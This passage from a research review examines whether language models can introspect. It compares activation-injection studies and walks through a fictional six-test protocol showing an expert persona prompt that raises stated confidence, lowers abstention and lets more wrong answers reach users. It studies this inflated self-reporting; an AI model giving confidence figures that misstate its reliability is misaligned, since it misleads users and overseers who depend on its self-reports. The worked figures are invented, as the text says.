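Two checks show that the test could have detected a real ability. A probe on Qwen's activations identified altered runs with 95.8% accuracy, and one on Mistral's with 75.0%. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report this kind of change. The copy reported every change made with 100 new patterns and raised no false alarms in 100 sham trials. The original models therefore had usable information in their activations that didn't appear in their answers.

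In Qwen, the planted state had some effect on the confidence rating. The model denied any change on all 94 altered trials and all 96 sham trials with readable answers, but its average confidence in that denial was 0.620 after a real change and 0.858 after a sham. Its confidence separated sham trials from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.647 (interval 0.572 to 0.723).

In signal detection terms, Qwen may have had a criterion so strict that its answer never switched, even though the evidence behind the answer varied. But the alteration might have lowered Qwen's confidence in any answer, including one about the capital of France. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to ask for its confidence in an unrelated answer under the same alteration. The result was also the largest of eight such results, and Ferrara didn't correct for picking the largest.

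### Naming one position out of ten

Asking where an injection took place avoids much of the problem with yes-or-no answers, because a tendency to report something doesn't help a model pick the right place. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, showed three models ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of the words or at none. The model had to name the position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of each answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written.

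The researchers also looked for the parts of the model that produced the answer. Each layer's attention consists of separate units called heads. In each model, they found a set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer that help to select which position it reports. The last column of the table shows the results of resetting the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection.

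| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" | Wrongly answered "none" after an injection, before → after reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 37.7% → 81.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 25.3% → 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 23.8% → 80.7% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so a general bias can't explain these results. With the gate heads reset, all three models still mostly answered "none", even when the router heads carried information about the position. When the two sets of heads came from injections at different positions, the models' answers matched the router heads' injection position in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' in 3% to 5%.

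This could explain Ferrara's finding. A model could hold information about a change and still deny the change because a separate step blocks the report. Zou and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in an earlier paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* by Macar, Yang and colleagues, in which "gate" features produce a default "no" unless other features suppress them. Nobody has shown that this happens in Ferrara's Qwen model.

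The accuracy figures apply to favourable cases. Zou and colleagues searched each model's English vocabulary, kept the 300 concepts the model located best, and tested it on 100 of them. The injections were also three to six times as large as the activations they changed.

The selection also weakens Zou and colleagues' evidence against a detector of general anomalies. They found that random patterns of the same size produced almost no correct answers (0% to 6.7%) and no more reports than sham trials. But they had selected only the concepts for success, and Ferrara points out that a random pattern usually disrupts a model less than a meaningful one of equal size. A fairer control would match the patterns by their effect on the output and select both kinds in the same way.

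### Why the findings differ

| Study | Planted change | Possible answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Concepts, in Claude models | Free text | About 20% detected and named by Opus 4.1, with no false alarms |
| *Detecting the Disturbance* | Concepts | Yes or no | No detection beyond a general shift towards yes |
| *Can LLMs Introspect?* | Concepts, in five open models | Two or three options | Injections confused with odd prompts |
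| Ferrara | Changes without a concept, in eight open models | Yes or no, with confidence | Answers at chance, but informative confidence in one model |
| Zou and colleagues | Selected concepts, in three open models | Ten positions or "none" | 44% to 66% correct |

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement, and both sets of results could be correct for the same model. Zou and colleagues used large injections of selected concepts, told the models what to look for, and gave them ten places to choose from. Ferrara made changes that didn't represent any concept and asked a question that some models always answered the same way.

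Post-training also matters. Macar and colleagues found detection strongest when the model was playing its trained assistant character, and in Lindsey's experiments differences in training changed the rates of both hits and false alarms. Since the studies also used different models, we can't tell how much of the gap between Claude and the open models comes from ability, from training or from the test.

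The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activations exceed a certain size would be reliable without monitoring anything as an internal state. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, provided the disturbance doesn't translate directly into an answer. They cite the gate heads as evidence of an intermediate step, but a size detector followed by a lookup of the position would also have two steps.

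### From planted concepts to ordinary confidence

The positive results show that information about an internal state can reach a model's report without passing through the text. They give only modest support for reading an ordinary "90% sure" as a report of an internal state. An injected concept is a large disturbance that does not occur in training, whereas the internal difference between a well-founded answer and a doubtful one may be small. Detecting that something happened is also easier than estimating a particular quantity.

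The low success rate also makes a denial weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection and a model reports 20% of them, with no false alarms. A report is then conclusive, but a denial only lowers the chance of an injection from 50% to 44%. If confidence worked in the same way, an expression of doubt would be informative, but its absence wouldn't mean much.

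One experiment is a closer match to confidence because it planted numbers instead of concepts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes work from 2025 in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five features of things such as flats or fridges, and the training examples contained the choices but never the weights. The models' reports of the weights correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, and training on accurate reports raised these correlations to about 0.75 for new people. So models can report graded quantities that were never stated in their training examples. But the weights were lasting preferences, and the models may have recalled a learned fact about themselves rather than read a current state.

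The negative results don't directly apply to stated confidence either. Ferrara argues that they cast doubt on any oversight that relies on a model's account of itself, including confidence ratings. But learning to report a scaled activation would rarely have helped models in training, whereas information about whether an answer is right is useful in many tasks. The swap experiment on Gemma 3 is more relevant to stated confidence than any of these studies because it used a state the model had produced itself, and failure to detect an artificial change doesn't invalidate its result.

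Stated confidence can also be useful without meeting all of Lindsey's criteria. A model that rereads its answer, spots a mistake and lowers its confidence has relied on its own output, so the report fails the internality criterion. The lower number still helps the user, even though another model reading the same answer might have produced it.

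## A worked test of one change in stated confidence

Any one of these tests can mislead when used alone, so the fictional example below uses six. A model answers 1,000 four-option questions and rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. A developer then adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation: "You are a senior expert in this field." Mean stated confidence rises from 70 to 85, while accuracy stays at 65%. The developer wants to know whether the prompt changed an internal state of the model or only the confidence it reports.

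Real models have behaved much like this. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave science questions to Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models stated higher confidence when playing an expert than when playing a layman, though their accuracy was similar. Xu and colleagues suggest that answering and estimating confidence are distinct processes. But the models were estimating how many of ten questions they would get right, without seeing their answers, so they may have sensibly predicted a high score for an expert.

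### Fixing the answers and the predictions

A prompt can change answers without changing accuracy, for example if it corrects 50 wrong answers and makes 50 correct ones wrong. It may also lower accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that expert prompts did so in all four subject groups of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

The researcher therefore collects one set of answers without the system prompt, then asks the model for its confidence in those answers with and without the prompt. The researcher always places the answer in the model's own turn, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state more confidence in answers that seem to be theirs. Mean confidence still rises from 70 to 85, so different answers can't explain the change. With a control prompt, "The user is a senior expert in this field", the mean is 71.

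There are three hypotheses:

- The model now estimates that its answers are more likely to be right.
- The model is readier to stand by its answers, but doesn't judge them more likely to be right.
- The model uses the scale differently and writes 85 where it used to write 70.

Before running the tests, the researcher writes down what each hypothesis predicts.

| Test | Access needed | Higher estimate of correctness | Greater readiness to commit | Different use of the scale |
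|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AUROC and calibration | Text | Same AUROC, worse calibration | Same AUROC, worse calibration | Same AUROC, worse calibration |
| 2. Token probability | Output probabilities | Rises, unless the estimate forms after the answer | No change | No change |
| 3. Reading before the confidence question | Activations | Probes for correctness and for keeping the answer both rise | Only the probe for keeping the answer rises | No change |
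| 4. Abstention | Text | Falls | Falls | No change |
| 5. Choices between pairs, with the prompt applied to one answer | Text | That answer gains equally as "more likely right" and "rather send" | That answer gains more as "rather send" | No change |
| 6. Swap between runs | Activations | Confidence follows the donor | Confidence follows the donor | Confidence doesn't follow the donor |

The researcher also decides how small a difference has to be to count as no change, such as 3 percentage points either way. To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher uses a paired bootstrap. This means drawing 1,000 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, recomputing the difference between the prompts, and repeating the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, the measure has changed. If it lies entirely within 3 points of zero,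 any change is too small to matter. If neither is true, the result is inconclusive.

A positive control helps interpret results that show no change. The researcher adds a reliable passage supporting the answer, which should raise the model's estimate that the answer is correct. If a measure doesn't change in this control either, its lack of change in the original test isn't evidence against an internal change.

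### AUROC, calibration and token probabilities

The model uses three confidence levels in each condition.

| Number of answers | Share right | Confidence without the prompt | Confidence with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 60 | 75 |
| 400 | 65% | 70 | 85 |
| 300 | 80% | 80 | 95 |

Calibration error rises from 5 to 20 percentage points, and AUROC is 0.64 in both conditions. All three hypotheses predict both results, but the test does rule out the possibility that the prompt made the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

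As a simple check, the researcher repeats the ratings on a second scale, the ten labelled classes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The most common class moves from "Very good chance" to "Highly likely", so the rise isn't limited to numerical ratings. A reporting bias could still raise the ratings on both scales.

The researcher next measures the token probability of the answer letter in the prompt that asks for an answer, and divides it by the total for all four letters. The fixed answers came from the run without the expert prompt, which could favor them in that condition. Kim and Kang found that, under a given prompt, the answer produced by that prompt had a token probability 0.187 higher than the same model's answer from another prompt. Such an advantage could hide a real rise under the expert prompt, so the researcher uses only the 960 questions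 that the model answers identically under both prompts. The average probability is 0.72 without the expert prompt and 0.73 with it, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.03.

### A wrong verdict from stopping too early

So far, every confidence number is 15 points higher, AUROC is the same, and the model favours its answers no more strongly than before. From these results alone, a researcher might conclude that the prompt changed only how the model uses the scale, and recommend subtracting 15 from every number.

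The subtraction would restore the old calibration. The verdict would still be premature, because neither test can detect a state that forms after the model has chosen its answer. Such a state could affect both how the model rates the answer and what it does with it.

### A reading before the confidence question

The researcher records activations at the line break after the answer, before any text about confidence or abstaining. One probe estimates the chance that the answer is right, and another estimates the chance that the model will keep it when allowed to abstain. The researcher trains both on 1,000 other questions, without the expert prompt.

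| System prompt | Chance of being right | Chance of keeping the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Control | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Expert | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The rise from 0.70 to 0.77 is evidence of an internal change that the confidence question didn't cause. A greater readiness to commit fits the rise better than a higher estimate of correctness does.

Two problems limit this evidence. First, the activations also carry information about the system prompt, so the second probe may be responding to the expert role itself. It is unlikely to be responding to the words alone, because the control prompt contains nearly the same words and barely moves the probe. Second, the correctness probe may be too weak to register a change. That is less likely if the positive control, a supporting passage, raises the probe's output and the expert prompt doesn't.

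### Abstention under a neutral prompt

The model now sees each question and answer again and chooses between showing the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The decision prompt gives no advice about caution. The researcher should try the prompt on a few questions first, because a model that almost never abstains has little room to abstain less. In Kumaran's main experiment, abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83% across the models without reasoning.

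| | Without the expert prompt | With the expert prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 300 | 220 |
| Right answers shown | 500 | 542 |
| Wrong answers shown | 200 | 238 |

Abstention falls by 8 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 to 10. Anyone who stopped at the early verdict would have missed this drop. Subtracting 15 from the confidence numbers would not stop users from seeing the 38 additional wrong answers.

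The fall doesn't prove that the model is surer of its answers. It may have learned that experts seldom say "I don't know" and started applying that rule regardless of the answer. The next test removes the option to abstain.

### Choices between pairs of questions

The researcher shows the model two questions with its answers and asks it to choose between the answers. The ordinary system prompt won't work here because it applies to the whole conversation, so it could raise confidence in both answers equally and leave the choice unchanged. Kirsch and colleagues similarly point out that El Greco's paintings don't show that his vision was normal.

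The researcher therefore puts a line before each question, either "You are answering this question as a senior expert" or "You are answering this question as an assistant". Before using these lines, the researcher checks that the expert line has about the same effect on ordinary ratings as the system prompt. The test uses 1,000 pairs of answers that had equal stated confidence without the prompt, in random order. In each pair, only one question has the expert line.

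The model picks the answer with the expert line 57% of the time when asked which is more likely to be right, and 67% of the time when asked which it would rather send to a user. If the expert line had no effect, both figures would be close to 50%. The model gives no rating, so a difference in how it uses a confidence scale can't explain either result.

The larger effect on sending favours readiness to commit as the explanation. The 57% is harder to interpret. The prompt may have slightly raised the model's estimate of correctness, or readiness to commit may also affect how the model judges correctness. The model may also treat the word "expert" as evidence that an answer is right.

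### The cancellation test with a system prompt

To adapt the human cancellation test, the researcher asks the model for a comparative rating. The model sees a reference answer, then a second answer, and rates how likely the second is to be right compared with the first. A rating of 50 means equally likely, and higher numbers favour the second. The researcher uses pairs whose ratings average 50 when neither answer has the expert line.

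| Expert line applied to | If confidence in that answer rises | If the model writes numbers 15 higher | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated answer only | Above 50 | 65 | 59 |
| Reference only | Below 50 | 65 | 45 |
| Both | 50 | 65 | 52 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The fall to 45 is the most useful result, because a habit of writing higher numbers would raise the rating wherever the expert line appeared. If that habit applied only to the ordinary confidence scale, all four results would be 50.

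The cancellation in the third row depends on the line having equal effects on the two answers, which the researcher can check. Let a be the effect on the rated answer, b the effect on the reference, and h a general habit of giving higher ratings whenever an expert line is present. If these effects simply add together, then:

- a + h = 9
- −b + h = −5
- a − b + h = 2

Adding the first two equations gives a − b + 2h = 4. Subtracting the third gives h = 2, so a and b are both 7. The line has equal effects in the two positions, and the model also has a small habit of giving higher ratings. If b had been much smaller than a, the ratings would not have cancelled even without this habit.

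As with people, the reversal doesn't rule out a mistaken belief about the object. A model that treats any answer labelled "expert" as reliable would also show the reversal.

### Swapping the state between runs

The last test checks whether the state after the answer contributes to the higher rating. The donor and recipient runs have the same question and answer and differ only in the system prompt. The researcher copies the donor's activations at the line break into the recipient, then asks for a rating in one copy of the conversation and a decision in another. Because the question is the same, the copied activations can't carry information about a different topic.

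| Recipient's prompt | Activations from | Stated confidence | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Its own run | 70 | 30% |
| None | Control prompt | 70 | 30% |
| None | Expert prompt | 77 | 26% |
| Expert | No prompt | 79 | 25% |
| Expert | Its own run | 85 | 22% |

Swapping the activations reproduces 7 points of the 15-point rise in one direction and removes 6 points in the other. The swap also changes abstention, so the copied activations affect more than how the model writes a number. They may still contain a general instruction to behave like an expert, which would affect both stated confidence and abstention.

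Slightly more than half of the rise doesn't pass through this position. Some of that portion may come from the model using the scale differently. Some may also reach the rating by other routes, since Kumaran and colleagues found that replacing the activations at the line break only partly disrupted ratings.

### From results to a verdict

| Result pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The positive control works, but the expert prompt leaves tests 2 to 6 unchanged | Different use of the scale |
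| Both probes rise, abstention falls, the two pair questions shift equally and the swap carries the rise | Higher estimate of correctness, especially if token probability also rises |
| Only the probe for keeping the answer rises, abstention falls, "rather send" shifts more and the swap carries the rise | Greater readiness to commit |
| The evidence favours readiness, but the swap carries only part of the rise | Greater readiness explains part of the rise, and the source of the rest is unknown |
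| Abstention falls, but the probes, pair choices and swap show no change | A new rule about when to abstain, probably with different use of the scale |
| The probes rise, but abstention and pair choices stay the same | Inconclusive, because the probes may be responding to the system prompt |
| The control prompt has the same effects as the expert prompt | The effect doesn't depend on calling the model an expert |
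| The answers change along with the confidence | Inconclusive until the researcher repeats the tests with fixed answers |
| The intervals include both zero and changes large enough to matter | Inconclusive, and the test needs more questions |

The fictional case matches the fourth row. The expert prompt changed an internal state that affects both ratings and decisions. The results fit a change in readiness to commit better than a higher estimate of correctness, though the estimate may also have risen slightly. The researcher could test this by changing the penalty for mistakes, which should affect readiness but not the estimate.

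### What a closed model allows

Outside researchers can't read or replace the activations of the main commercial models, which rules out tests 3 and 6. Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get:

- OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, provides no log-probabilities and doesn't let users set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.
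- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't allow that setting, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they are the ones to try. In user tests reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, some earlier models returned the probability of the chosen token with reasoning off, but often gave an error when asked for alternatives as well.
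- J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities. The reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer provide them, by design.

Where token probabilities are missing, the researcher can measure agreement among repeated answers instead, using the default temperature if necessary.

Some models also make it harder to collect an answer under one system prompt and a rating under another. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it replies, and returns an error if a developer changes the system prompt and then sends back its earlier reasoning. The researcher can instead copy only the visible answer into a new conversation. The model then rates the answer without access to the reasoning behind it, so the researcher needs to copy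 the answer this way in both conditions.

The calibration, abstention, pair-choice and cancellation tests need only text. In the fictional case, they would be enough to reject the early verdict, because a change confined to the confidence scale wouldn't reduce abstention or reverse the comparative rating. They would support the claim that the expert prompt both raised the model's stated confidence and made it more willing to give its answers.

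Changes in the text-based tests wouldn't show that an internal state had changed before the model read the confidence question. The model could produce the same text by applying a learned rule for acting like an expert separately to ratings, decisions and comparisons. If the text-based tests showed no change while the positive control worked, the best explanation would be that the model was using the scale differently, though an internal change could still have occurred without affecting any of the tested behaviour.
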